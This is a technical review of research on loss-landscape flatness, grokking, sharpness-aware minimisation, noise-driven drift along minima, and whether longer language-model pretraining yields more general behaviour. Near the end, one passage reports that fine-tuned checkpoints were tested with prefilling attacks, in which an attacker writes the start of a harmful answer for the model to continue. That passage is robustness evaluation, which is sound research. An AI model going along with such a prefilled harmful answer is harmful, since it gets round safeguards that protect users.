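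A hundredfold shift is much larger than anything Opazo found in ordinary networks. In five CIFAR-10 networks without artificial shifts, B was initially 10% to 12% above its corrected value, and weight decay reduced the difference. But rewarding B makes the shared part of the rows grow at every step. When Opazo did not limit that part, it grew uncontrollably by epoch 4 in all five test runs. Han and colleagues limit the total weight, which prevents unlimited growth, but the shared part could still take up much of that total and leave less weight for telling classes apart.

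Opazo also checked whether a high B delays grokking when it has no effect on predictions. In five modular-arithmetic runs, changing only the shared part of the last layer kept B about 100 times as high as in their matched controls. Every run began to generalise at exactly the same step as its control. A high B therefore can't prevent generalisation by itself, although rewarding B can still disrupt training.

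### Longer runs on CIFAR-10

Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs reproduced part of the original result. Networks rewarded for B were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than their controls, with gaps from 7.0 to 16.6 points. After Opazo removed the reward and changed the optimiser settings, accuracy rose by an average of 11.9 points.

This confirms that the procedure suppresses accuracy and then lets it recover. Evidence of a delay like grokking was weaker. Opazo counted a delay only if a network had memorised its training data while still trailing its control by at least ten points on test data. No run met both conditions, since three memorised the data but had smaller gaps, and two had large enough gaps but had not memorised it. Han and colleagues' released code, run unchanged, met both conditions in one of three runs. Two variants using the corrected measure met them in one of five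 runs and two of five runs.

In Opazo's modular addition experiments, none of the runs that generalised did so the required 3,000 steps later than its control. Three other runs had not generalised by step 100,000, so a longer delay remains possible. Even the corrected measure was more than 100 times as high as exact relative flatness in these networks. Opazo concludes that the experiments do not resolve whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

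### Flat networks that still memorise

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tried the opposite, using SAM, which lowers the worst loss near the current weights, to make networks flatter during grokking. Harwani's and Opazo's papers are both single-author preprints, and neither lists a conference or journal that has accepted it.

Harwani trained one-layer and two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. He compared training with weight decay, with SAM, with both and with neither. He tried several values of SAM's radius ρ. He counted a run as having generalised once its accuracy on both training and unseen pairs passed 99%.

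No run without weight decay did so. That includes all 180 runs with SAM alone and all 20 with neither method. With weight decay, alone or combined with SAM, 198 of 200 runs generalised. The table shows some of the results for addition modulo 97:

| Layers | Training method | Runs that generalised | Final accuracy on unseen pairs | Average epochs needed | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
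| 1 | Neither | 0 of 5 | 26% | – | 0.0017 |
| 1 | SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34% | – | 0.00001 |
| 1 | Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 11,169 | 0.16 |
| 1 | Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2,798 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Neither | 0 of 5 | 35% | – | 4.1 |
| 2 | SAM, ρ = 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 30% | – | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Weight decay | 4 of 5 | 82% | 6,770 | 23,300 |
| 2 | Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 4,255 | 5.3 |

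The networks trained with SAM alone were by far the flattest, as measured by the largest eigenvalue, but none learned the rule. A low largest eigenvalue is therefore not sufficient for generalisation. This does not contradict Han and colleagues, who argue only that flatness is necessary.

Harwani also rejects the claim that flatness is necessary for generalisation, because weight decay often produced sharper networks that generalised. At least for one-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113, his results show that generalisation does not require a low B, Han and colleagues' own measure. B averaged about 14,300 for networks trained with weight decay and SAM at ρ = 1.25, all of which generalised, but only 48 for the memorising networks trained with neither method.

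But confidence may explain much of the pattern in both directions. As Andriushchenko and colleagues pointed out, curvature under cross-entropy loss shrinks as a network grows more confident, and weight decay limits how confident it becomes. The one-layer networks trained with neither method had a Hessian eigenvalue about 90 times lower than those trained with weight decay, even though they were not trained to be flat. Harwani points out that B changes with confidence, but the eigenvalue does too, so his results do not show whether flatness would matter among equally confident networks.

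### Equal flatness with different weights

Harwani also constructs two small networks in which differences in confidence play no part. Both use squared error and fit their training data exactly. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct answer is the product of the first two numbers.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, each a list of ten numbers that are either 1 or −1. The memorising network has 100 hidden neurons, one per example. Each neuron's incoming weights equal the numbers in its example, and its constant offset is −9. On that example the neuron outputs 10 − 9 = 1. Any other list differs in at least one place, which lowers the weighted sum from 10 to 8 or less, so the rectifier outputs 0. The network therefore gives the correct output for every training example and 0 for every other list.

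The general network has four hidden neurons, one for each combination of signs in the first two places. Each neuron has weights only for those two numbers and an offset of −1. If a list starts with 1 and −1, the matching neuron outputs 2 − 1 = 1 and the others output 0, so the matching neuron's output weight of −1 gives the correct answer. The network is correct for all possible lists.

Both networks fit their data exactly, so the Hessian trace is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, averaged over the training examples. In both networks, exactly one neuron responds to each example. The derivative is 1 for that neuron's output weight, and 1 or −1 for each of its ten possible incoming weights and its offset. The trace is therefore 12 for both networks.

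The two networks' weights differ greatly in size. In the memorising network, the squares for each neuron are 10 for the incoming weights, 81 for the offset and 1 for the output weight, which add up to 92 per neuron, or 9,200 across 100 neurons. In the general network they add up to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 per neuron, or 16 across four neurons. Weight decay would therefore favour the general network, while the Hessian trace can't distinguish the two.

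The largest eigenvalue does distinguish the two networks, but by that measure the memorising network is flatter, contrary to the flat-minima account. No two examples share a neuron in the memorising network, so its curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, with an eigenvalue of 0.12 in each. In the general network, about 25 examples share each neuron and their curvature adds up. If the examples are evenly spread, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.

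Like Wen and colleagues' results for two-layer networks, *Flat Minima and Generalization* counts against the idea that flatness is enough for good generalisation. It shows that even in convex problems, which have no separate valleys where training could get stuck, flat solutions can do badly on new data while sharp ones generalise as well as possible.

Weight decay may not be the only route to generalisation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) supports its importance, describing it as a threshold for forming the repeating patterns that networks use in modular addition. But *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) examines a setup that groks faster without weight decay. That setup also keeps activations at a fixed size and starts the network with repeating patterns, so these features might partly substitute for weight decay. Harwani limits his causal claim to grokking with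 the standard optimisers he used, run on the full training set at each step.

### How much SAM speeds up grokking

The largest speed-up came from the one-layer network learning addition modulo 97. With weight decay alone, the network took an average of 11,169 epochs to generalise. Adding SAM with ρ = 1 reduced this to 2,798, a speed-up of about four times. Larger values of ρ generally helped up to 1, but at 1.25 the speed-up fell to 2.5 times.

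The speed-ups were smaller for two-layer networks, at most 2.0 times for addition modulo 113 and 1.6 times for addition modulo 97, and one value of ρ slowed training slightly. SAM computes two gradients per step, so a fourfold reduction in epochs saves about half the computation, and a twofold reduction saves almost none.

These matched runs are good evidence that SAM can speed up grokking, but flatness may not be the reason. One-layer networks trained with both SAM and weight decay usually ended at sharper solutions than those trained with weight decay alone. For the fastest group, the largest eigenvalue was almost five times as high. Harwani measured these eigenvalues at the end of training, so the networks could have been flatter when they began to generalise.

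Harwani's explanation is that SAM makes memorising solutions unstable at smaller eigenvalues. SAM behaves as if an eigenvalue ℓ were ℓ × (1 + γℓ), where γ grows with ρ, which lowers the stability limit from its usual value of 2/η. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the limit falls from 20 to about 12.4. A memorising solution with an eigenvalue of 15 would then be stable under gradient descent but not under SAM. Harwani proposes that weight decay moves the network into the range between these limits and that SAM then pushes it out.

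His proof covers only the memorising solution. It does not show that SAM would settle at the general one, which has the higher largest eigenvalue in the example above. Weight decay may not lead to the unstable range either. Harwani's construction allows the incoming weights to shrink and the output weights to grow by the same factor. With ten numbers per list and 100 examples, reaching an eigenvalue of 15 this way raises the memorising network's sum of squared weights from 9,200 to about 13,700, so weight decay would work against this change. With 100 numbers per list, reaching the same eigenvalue lowers the sum, so the explanation could work.

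Harwani reports similar speed-ups when he adds SAM to image and language tasks, including CIFAR-10 and SST-5. He acknowledges that these tasks make it much harder to isolate what causes generalisation. The results also depend on the accuracy he required before counting a network as having generalised. For IMDb film reviews, which are either positive or negative, he required only 54%, when guessing would give about 50%.

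## Whether training keeps flattening the solution after the loss levels off

Training can keep flattening the solution after the loss levels off if the gradients stay noisy once the network has fitted its data. Researchers have proved this for networks trained on deliberately noisy labels and observed it in small experiments. The evidence from language models is much weaker. Most training schedules also lower the learning rate, which slows the flattening and may reverse it.

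The speed of flattening connects the two disputes. If flattening is slow and flatter solutions are better, a run with a fixed training budget could end before the network benefits.

### How noise moves weights along a set of minima

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that the weights can drift steadily in one direction at zero loss, even though the gradient there is zero and the noise averages to zero. They studied label noise, which means adding a fresh random error to the correct answer at every step. In the simplest version, the error is +δ or −δ with equal probability.

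We can see how the drift arises in a curved valley with loss ½·a(v)·u², where u is the position across the valley and a(v) is the curvature at position v along it.

1. Noise pushes the weights away from the bottom, and the slope pulls them back. With label noise, steeper valleys have both stronger pushes and a stronger pull, so u² averages about ηδ²/2 whatever the curvature.
2. Away from the bottom, the gradient along the valley is ½·a′(v)·u². This doesn't average to zero, because u² is positive on both sides.
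3. Gradient descent multiplies that gradient by η, so v moves by about −η²δ²·a′(v)/4 per step, towards lower curvature.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derive the same rate for networks with many weights, with the Hessian trace in place of a(v). Training first takes about 1/η steps to reach the set of minima, then drifts along it over about 1/η² steps. These are about 10 and 100 steps when η = 0.1, and about 1,000 and a million when η = 0.001.

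Batch size matters too, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) find in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that the strength of the drift is ησ²/B, where σ is the size of the label noise and B is the batch size. The time scale is then B/(η²σ²) steps, or 25,600 steps for η = 0.1, σ = 1 and batches of 256. They also find that a common momentum setting, 0.9, makes the drift ten times as strong. *Flatter, faster* (2022) derives a similar rule for SGD with momentum, in which halving the noise strength quadruples the time the drift takes.

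### A drift that changes the function

Drift can change which features a network uses. Consider a network with four weights and two inputs, whose output is u1·v1·x1 + u2·v2·x2. It trains on one example, x = (2, 1), with the answer 2. Using only the first input fits this example, and so does using only the second:

| | First input only | Second input only |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | u1 = v1 = 1 | u2 = v2 = √2 |
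| Output for (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Hessian trace | 8 | 4 |
| Output for (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

With squared error, the trace at zero loss is 4(u1² + v1²) + (u2² + v2²). The first input is twice as large, so its weights count four times as much. Label noise therefore favours the second solution, although its weights are larger.

Suppose η = 0.01, the label noise is +1 or −1, and the first input supplies nearly all of the output. One noisy step multiplies the first input's weights by 0.98 or 1.02, and the second input's weights by 0.99 or 1.01. After one step with each noise value, the first input's weights have shrunk by 0.04%, because 0.98 × 1.02 = 0.9996, while the second input's weights have shrunk by only 0.01%.

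The output is now slightly too low, so gradient descent enlarges all the weights to restore the fit. It enlarges the first input's weights by 0.04% and the second input's by 0.02%. The first input's weights are then back where they started, while the second input's are 0.01% larger. Over many such steps, the network comes to rely on the second input instead of the first.

By this calculation, raising the second input's share of the output from 1% to 99% takes about 6.9/(η²δ²) steps, which is 69,000 steps at η = 0.01 and 6.9 million at η = 0.001. The network fits its example much sooner, because at η = 0.01 each step removes about 8% of the remaining error. During the drift, the trace falls from 7.96 to 4.04, but the average loss on the noisy labels falls only from about 0.52 to 0.51, so training would look finished from the loss curve alone.

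The drift takes the network from the rule x1 to the rule 2·x2, which improves generalisation if the correct answer is always 2·x2 and worsens it if the correct answer is x1. The drift depends only on curvature on the training example, which contains no information about which rule is true.

Li and colleagues prove that the drift helps in a larger version of this problem, where only a few of many inputs matter. With label noise, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to k·ln d, where d is the number of inputs and k is the number that matter. For 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is about 92 multiplied by a constant the theorem doesn't specify.

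The comparison is with gradient descent without label noise, started from very large weights so that the network behaves almost like a linear model. For the linear version, the expected test error is at least 1 − n/d times the squared length of the true rule, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 inputs, the error is at least 90% of that squared length, however long training lasts. In this case extra steps help only if there is label noise, because the noise's flatness penalty favours rules that use few inputs, as the true rule does.

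### Flattening that leaves the function unchanged

In the two-weight network with output w2·w1·x, label noise also lowers the trace, but the function stays the same. When the only training input is 1, each step multiplies the difference w1² − w2² by 1 − η²g², where g is the network's error, including the label noise. At η = 0.01 with noise of +1 or −1, the difference shrinks by about 0.01% per step, so it halves roughly every 6,900 steps.

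A network that starts at (2, 0.5) therefore drifts towards (1, 1), and its Hessian trace falls from 4.25 to 2. Apart from small fluctuations, w1·w2 stays at 1, so the drift doesn't change the output for any input. A plot of the trace would look much like the one for the two-input network, even though the drift in that network changed the answer for (1, 1) from 1 to 2. Researchers have to test a network on inputs outside the training data, as well as measure its curvature, to find out whether flattening matters.

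A linear regression model doesn't drift, because all its solutions are equally flat. Blanc and colleagues likewise report that the drift disappears in rectifier networks with only one layer of trainable weights.

The type of noise determines which measure of flatness falls. Label noise lowers the trace. When noise is equally strong in every direction, Li and colleagues find that the drift lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues, while the weights also move randomly along the set. The two measures can rank minima differently. Suppose one minimum has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, and another has 10 and 1. Label noise favours the second, because its trace is 11 rather than 100.01. Equally strong noise favours the first, because its eigenvalues multiply to 1 rather than 10, which makes the sum of their logarithms lower.

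Ordinary minibatch noise need not lower any fixed measure. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD moves in a cycle forever.

### What the theorems assume

Blanc and colleagues proved that a zero-error solution attracts training with label noise only if no neighbouring zero-error solution has a lower average squared gradient of the output. For squared error, this average is proportional to the Hessian trace. Li and colleagues point out that this local analysis holds for only about η^(−1.6) steps. At a learning rate of η = 0.001, that is about 63,000 of the million steps over which the drift takes place.

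Damian and colleagues extended the analysis to long runs with learning rates that need not be tiny, as long as they stay some margin below 2 divided by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Their upper limit on the number of steps is a polynomial in 1/η and the required accuracy, not exactly 1/η². They also found that a large learning rate changes what the drift penalises. An eigenvalue ℓ contributes

−(1/2η) × log(1 − ηℓ/2)

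to the penalty. For small ηℓ this is close to ℓ/4, which gives the trace. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.26, close to the expected 0.25, but an eigenvalue of 19 contributes 15 instead of 4.75. Large learning rates therefore make the drift faster and direct more of it at the largest eigenvalues.

Li and colleagues describe the whole path over about 1/η² steps and allow any type of noise, but their result holds exactly only as η approaches zero. They assume that the loss has three continuous derivatives, that the minima form a smooth surface, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction leading off this surface. Networks with rectifiers violate the first assumption because a rectifier has a kink at zero. Degenerate minima, where the loss rises as a fourth power or more slowly, violate the third.

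The noise must also persist at zero loss. If a network trained with squared error fits every example exactly, the gradient on each example is zero, so the weights stop moving whichever minibatch is chosen. Blanc and colleagues suggest that data no network can fit exactly might replace label noise. For example, ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with the label y + δ and once with y − δ, is the same as training with label noise.

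### Experiments with label noise

Blanc and colleagues tested the prediction on matrix sensing, using 2,500 measurements of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5. Training error quickly fell to zero with and without label noise. Test error then levelled off at a high value without label noise, but kept falling to zero with it, in a time that scaled as 1/η².

They saw a similar delay when fitting a curve through a few points with a two-layer rectifier network. Training with label noise first produced a curve that nearly fitted the points, then slowly shortened it to a length of about 4.3. Without label noise, the final length was about 5.2. Both experiments are favourable cases, because the simpler solution was also the one the researchers wanted.

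Damian and colleagues used a more realistic network, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without weight decay or augmentation. They started from two solutions that fitted the training data perfectly but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%. To produce the worse one, they first made the network memorise random labels. They then trained from each solution while randomly changing 20% of the labels at each step. The network that started at 76% reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights, and the one that started at 48% came within one percentage point of it. The Hessian trace fell as accuracy rose, and both changed faster at higher learning rates.

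This shows that noise can move a network out of a bad solution after its training loss has reached zero. It is weaker evidence that slow drift caused the improvement, because changing the labels also changes the loss. With two classes and 20% of labels flipped, for example, the best prediction gives the correct class a probability of 80%. A network that has fitted clean labels is usually far more confident than that, so it no longer starts at a minimum. Some of the improvement may have come from the large correction that follows, rather than from drift along a set of minima.

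SAM can flatten a network much faster than noise can. Its push along the curved valley towards lower curvature is proportional to ρ², while the push from noise is proportional to the average u². With ρ = 0.05, ρ² is 0.0025. With η = 0.001 and batches of 256, label noise of size 1 gives an average u² of about 0.000002, so SAM's push is more than a thousand times as strong.

Zhou, Wang and others found in a 2024 paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, that switching from SGD to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) for only the last few epochs gave nearly the same sharpness and test accuracy as using SAM throughout. A network can therefore still become flatter near the end of training. But SAM is designed to seek flatter minima, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would reach an equally flat solution if it ran for longer.

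### How lowering the learning rate affects curvature

The drift per step is proportional to η², so it slows faster than the learning rate falls. Under a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the total drift is three eighths of what the same number of steps at the peak rate would produce. The last fifth of the schedule contributes about 0.1% of its total drift. The solution may then seem to have stopped flattening only because the weights barely move.

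Doubling the number of steps under such a schedule stretches the whole learning-rate curve, which doubles the drift. Adding steps at the final, tiny learning rate causes almost no further drift. Two runs with the same number of extra steps could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether flattening continues.

Lowering the learning rate η also raises the stability limit on sharpness, 2/η. The network can then move into sharper regions if the loss is lower there, so learning rate decay late in training might undo some of the earlier flattening.

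In 2026, Galli and colleagues observed this combination of smaller steps and greater sharpness in image networks trained without minibatch noise. They compared several rules for choosing the step size. Under a rule that required the loss to fall at every step, the step size kept shrinking and the largest eigenvalue kept rising. Under rules that let the loss rise temporarily, steps stayed large and the eigenvalue often fell to its lowest possible value. Only the rule differed, which suggests that it affected the curvature. However, the first rule also takes smaller steps in response to curvature, so the shrinking steps and rising sharpness may have reinforced each other.

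The loss can drop when the learning rate falls even if the network hasn't found a better solution. In the valley with label noise, fluctuations across the valley add about a·ηδ²/4 to the loss. Cutting η by a factor of 16 quickly removes 15/16 of this excess, even if the position along the valley hardly changes.

### Curvature during language model pretraining

Zhou and colleagues studied how the loss landscape changes while language models train on large amounts of text. Most of their models had 93 or 170 million weights. The largest Hessian eigenvalues were very high just after the first update and then fell steeply. The same happened with other optimisers and in models with up to 530 million weights. Cohen and colleagues found the opposite in smaller networks, where sharpness rose early in training. The drop in the language models happened while the loss was also falling quickly, so it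 doesn't show that flattening continues after the loss levels off.

Later in training, after 20,480 steps, a run with batches of 0.49 million tokens had a wider basin than a run with batches of 7.8 million tokens, and the large-batch run had the lower loss. Width was measured by moving the weights along a random direction and recording how fast the loss rose.

They explain the result with a formula for how training chooses between basins:

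F = L + (τ/2) × log det H

L is the loss at the bottom of a basin, and log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues there. The noise level τ is proportional to η/B. In the long run, training is most likely to be in the basin with the lowest F.

Suppose basin A has a loss 0.02 lower than basin B, but its log det H is higher by 100. With τ = 0.001, A's greater sharpness adds 0.05 to its F, which outweighs the 0.02 difference in loss, so training favours the flatter basin B. If τ falls by a factor of 16, the sharpness adds only 0.003 and training favours A. On this account, cutting the learning rate late in training moves the network towards a sharper solution with a lower loss.

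The experiments only partly support this account. Both runs took the same number of steps, so the large-batch run processed 16 times as many tokens, about 160 billion compared with 10 billion. Its basin may have been narrower because it had learned more, not because it had less noise. The width along a random direction also depends on the scale of the weights, as Dinh and colleagues' objection implies.

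In the drift theory, the drift per training example is proportional to (η/B)², so dividing the learning rate by 16 or multiplying the batch size by 16 should slow the drift by a factor of 256. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that learning-rate decay and larger batches affect the loss in the same way. However, they compared only loss curves and did not measure how decay changed the curvature, so the theory's central prediction remains untested in their models.

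The formula also assumes every Hessian eigenvalue is positive, but their main models contain layers that can be rescaled against each other without changing the output. At least one eigenvalue must then be zero, which makes log det H infinitely negative. Another problem is that the formula describes where training would end up given unlimited time. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that jumps between basins take on the order of e^(1/η) steps when the learning rate η is small. At η = 0.01 this is about 10^43 steps, so a real run might never leave the basin it first enters.

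Another of their experiments suggests that a long noisy phase has little lasting effect on the loss. They started several runs with small batches and switched to larger ones at different times. The validation loss curves eventually merged regardless of when the switch happened. If more time with high noise permanently lowered the loss, the runs that switched later should have kept a lower loss. Zhou and colleagues say their theory can't fully explain why the curves merge. The runs could still have differed in curvature, or in how well they would perform after further training on another task.

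### Does the theory apply to text seen only once?

In one respect, language models fit the drift theory better than image classifiers do, because their gradient noise never vanishes. The next word in new text is often uncertain even for a perfect model, whereas a network can memorise a fixed set of images until the noise almost disappears.

This natural noise can have the same form as label noise. Suppose a particular word comes next with probability 0.8, and the model predicts it with probability 0.8. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the model's score for the word is −0.2 when the word appears and 0.8 when it doesn't. The average squared gradient is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which equals the curvature, p(1 − p). Li and colleagues prove that drift lowers the Hessian trace when the noise matches the curvature in every direction.

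The match is exact only when the model's predictions equal the true probabilities. Training of real language models usually stops while the loss is still falling, so the ordinary gradient is also moving the weights. Drift is visible only in directions where that gradient is even weaker than the weak push towards flatness. Such a run may never separate into the short fitting phase and long drift phase that the theory describes.

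Training on each piece of text only once also limits what drift could achieve, because the training loss already measures performance on new text. Models that reach the lowest possible loss must make the same predictions on that kind of text, so drift between them can't improve ordinary test loss. They can still differ on unusual inputs or in how easily they adapt to another task.

In 2022, Liu, Xie and others looked for such differences in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They compared models that had reached the lowest possible loss on simplified datasets. Training past that point or using larger models improved performance on other tasks, even though the pretraining loss stayed the same. Among models with equal loss, those with a lower Hessian trace tended to do better. The researchers also proved that ordinary minibatch noise favours flatter solutions in language models that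 have reached this minimum loss.

Of the work on language models, this comes closest to the conjecture linking the two disputes, because it connects longer training, lower curvature and better performance at the same loss. The connection is only a correlation, since none of these experiments changed flatness while holding everything else fixed. The simplified datasets also let the models reach a state that language models trained on ordinary text don't reach.

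Zhou and colleagues mainly used AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. A learning rate of 0.001 therefore has a different effect than it does in SGD, so one can't use 1/η² to predict how long the drift would take.

AdamW also applies weight decay, which can move weights along a set of minima without any noise. In Zhou and colleagues' batch-size experiments, weight decay shrank each weight by about 0.01% per step. Over 20,480 steps, this alone would reduce a weight to about 14% of its starting size. Rescaling the weights can itself change the Hessian, so a measured fall in curvature during such a run could come from weight decay instead of gradient noise.

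## Whether longer training gives more general representations

Training a language model for longer usually lowers its loss, but the evidence is mixed on whether its behaviour becomes more general. Large models apply general rules more often late in training, yet they can lose and regain this ability between neighbouring checkpoints. Very long runs can also make a model easier to damage when developers train it further.

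### What each side predicts

Training a model for longer can have three separate benefits. It can lower the loss on ordinary text. It can make the model's behaviour more general, so that it solves a task even when a memorised or superficial pattern points to a wrong answer. It can also make the model easier to adapt, so that it learns a new task without losing its old abilities when developers fine-tune it, as they usually do, by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A longer run can improve one of these and worsen another.

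If ordinary training runs stop too early, training a model far past the compute-optimal budget of about 20 tokens per weight should move it from superficial patterns to general rules. It should then keep using those rules, as networks usually do after grokking. If representations settle early, scores on tests of general behaviour should level off early too. Branwen's version of the hypothesis predicts less about such runs, because Branwen expects generality to come from huge models, small datasets and high cyclical learning rates rather than from extra tokens alone (*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*).

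### Tests where a shallow pattern gives the wrong answer

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed two families of language models with public data and checkpoints: OLMo3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. The models were trained on 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal amount of data, or roughly 180 to 1,800 tokens per weight. The researchers used only checkpoints from the main phase of training, when the text is in random order, so a planned change in the data can't explain differences between checkpoints.

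They wrote six kinds of test in which a shallow pattern conflicts with the real task:

| What the prompt contains | Final question | Shallow answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the labels swapped | A positive review | Positive | Negative |
| Algebra problems whose answers are all 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Claims that are obviously true or false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |
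| No examples | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| About 100 minor facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who is your doctor? | No fixed answer | That figure's doctor |

On the sums, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each swing took less than 1% of the training up to that point. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping and found it in both model families.

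In the historical-figure test, OLMo3-32B could name Hitler from the facts about 90% of the time once it had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. A few changed answers could produce most of that swing, because the test has only five questions per figure, whereas the test with sums has 494 questions.

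A small change inside the model can be enough to make accuracy collapse from 81% to 0%. Suppose the model scores the correct answer 0.5 higher than the shallow one on every question. The correct answer then gets 62% of the probability the two share, and accuracy is 100%. If the difference becomes −0.5, the correct answer gets 38% and accuracy is zero. The model could therefore have both solutions throughout, as Nanda and colleagues' network did while it was grokking, with small shifts determining which answer scores higher. These tests measure behaviour, so they can't show whether the general representation disappeared or the model stopped relying on it.

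### Noise, metrics and unstable steps

Wen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Random variation in the tests is unlikely to be the cause, because the same models had stable scores on ten ordinary datasets, and every result is an average over four random seeds. In every test except the one about historical figures, the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so the format of the model's replies couldn't affect the score.

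Accuracy can also exaggerate small changes, as the example above shows. The researchers therefore replaced it with the probability of the correct answer minus that of the shallow answer, and they still saw the jumps.

Training near the edge of stability might also make behaviour flip from step to step. To check this, the researchers restored the optimiser's saved state and trained an OLMo3-32B checkpoint for one more step on random training text. The answer probabilities barely changed, even with a learning rate of 0.01. This rules out flips within a single step, but not slower swings, such as those over 20 billion tokens, which would be 2,500 steps if each batch had 8 million tokens.

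Averaging checkpoints is a better test for slow swings in the weights. If the weights move back and forth across a valley in the loss, their average should lie near the middle and behave more consistently. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints made mode-hopping milder but did not remove it. Some of the instability may therefore come from these swings, but the rest needs another explanation.

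### Larger models hop on harder tasks

The 32-billion-weight OLMo3 model gave the general answer more often than the 7-billion-weight model, which stayed near 0% on a letter-counting test throughout training. Small models often kept using the shallow pattern. Large models stopped using it but sometimes returned to it, and on harder tasks they still switched between the shallow and general patterns.

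Both models in this comparison are trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one uses more than four times as much computation. When Wen and colleagues compared models at equal computation, the larger ones had no advantage. So a developer with a fixed amount of computation can't assume that a larger model trained for fewer steps will behave more generally.

A checkpoint that shows general behavior on one dataset may not show it on another. Across checkpoints, scores on two sets of film reviews with swapped labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on sentiment and topic classification had a correlation near zero. Scores on reworded versions of the same dataset, however, were strongly correlated. The hops between general and shallow behavior therefore seem to depend on the particular shallow pattern, although scores on different datasets were more correlated in larger models.

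### Choosing an earlier checkpoint

The researchers next tested whether these differences persist after further training. They chose two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one taken after 4.5 trillion tokens of training that did well on their tests and one taken after 4.9 trillion that did badly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

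They also fine-tuned both as general assistants and tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both tests than the final checkpoints from the main phase and from the later phase on selected data.

This is good evidence that the last checkpoint isn't always the best one to fine-tune. It doesn't show that shorter runs are generally better, because the researchers chose these two checkpoints for their unusually high and low scores.

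### The capacity explanation

Wen and colleagues suggest that general circuits compete for limited capacity with shallow ones that formed earlier, and that the most recent training data determines which circuits win. This is a conjecture, since they did not identify the competing circuits or measure how much capacity each one used.

One preliminary experiment supports the part about data. The researchers continued training an intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections of its original training data. With randomly chosen data, the model's behaviour on the sums kept switching back and forth. It settled on the shallow pattern when trained on data that had favoured that pattern in the original run, and on the correct answers when trained on data that had favoured those. Since the researchers used the same test to select the data and to judge the result, the experiment doesn't show that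 the selected data made the model more general on other tasks.

They also tested whether measures of simplicity or sharpness could identify the checkpoints that generalised. One was the share of the Fisher matrix's curvature that lies in its steepest direction. They calculated each measure in many layers and kept the layer with the strongest correlation. The average correlations were mostly between 0.35 and 0.56, but even a random measure reached 0.4 when its best layer was chosen. These measures were weak predictors of general behaviour, although this doesn't rule out other measures of flatness.

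Larger models and more training tokens made general behaviour more frequent, which supports part of the case for longer training. Scores on common datasets stabilised, which fits the view that ordinary abilities do. But the models did not reliably keep the general rule after they began using it, and neither side predicted these repeated reversals.

### Does grokking happen in a single pass?

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) claim that delayed generalisation also happens in ordinary language-model training, at different times for different kinds of data. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts.

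They count a training sample as memorised from step t* if, at every later checkpoint t,

loss(t) ≤ ε and |loss(t) − final loss| ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small thresholds. For each of four subjects, including mathematics and code, they examined 10,000 training samples and 10,000 benchmark questions. They grouped the samples by t*, grouped the questions by when the model began answering them consistently correctly, and paired the groups whose text was most similar. In the four mathematics pairs they display, accuracy leapt after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for samples memorised later.

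However, a low loss doesn't show that the model has memorised a sample. OLMoE saw most of its text only about once, so halfway through training it had not seen about half its samples. If the loss on one of these unseen samples is already low and stable, the model is predicting new text well, which is a form of generalisation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. Their result may show only that a model can predict a kind of text before it can answer benchmark questions about the same subject.

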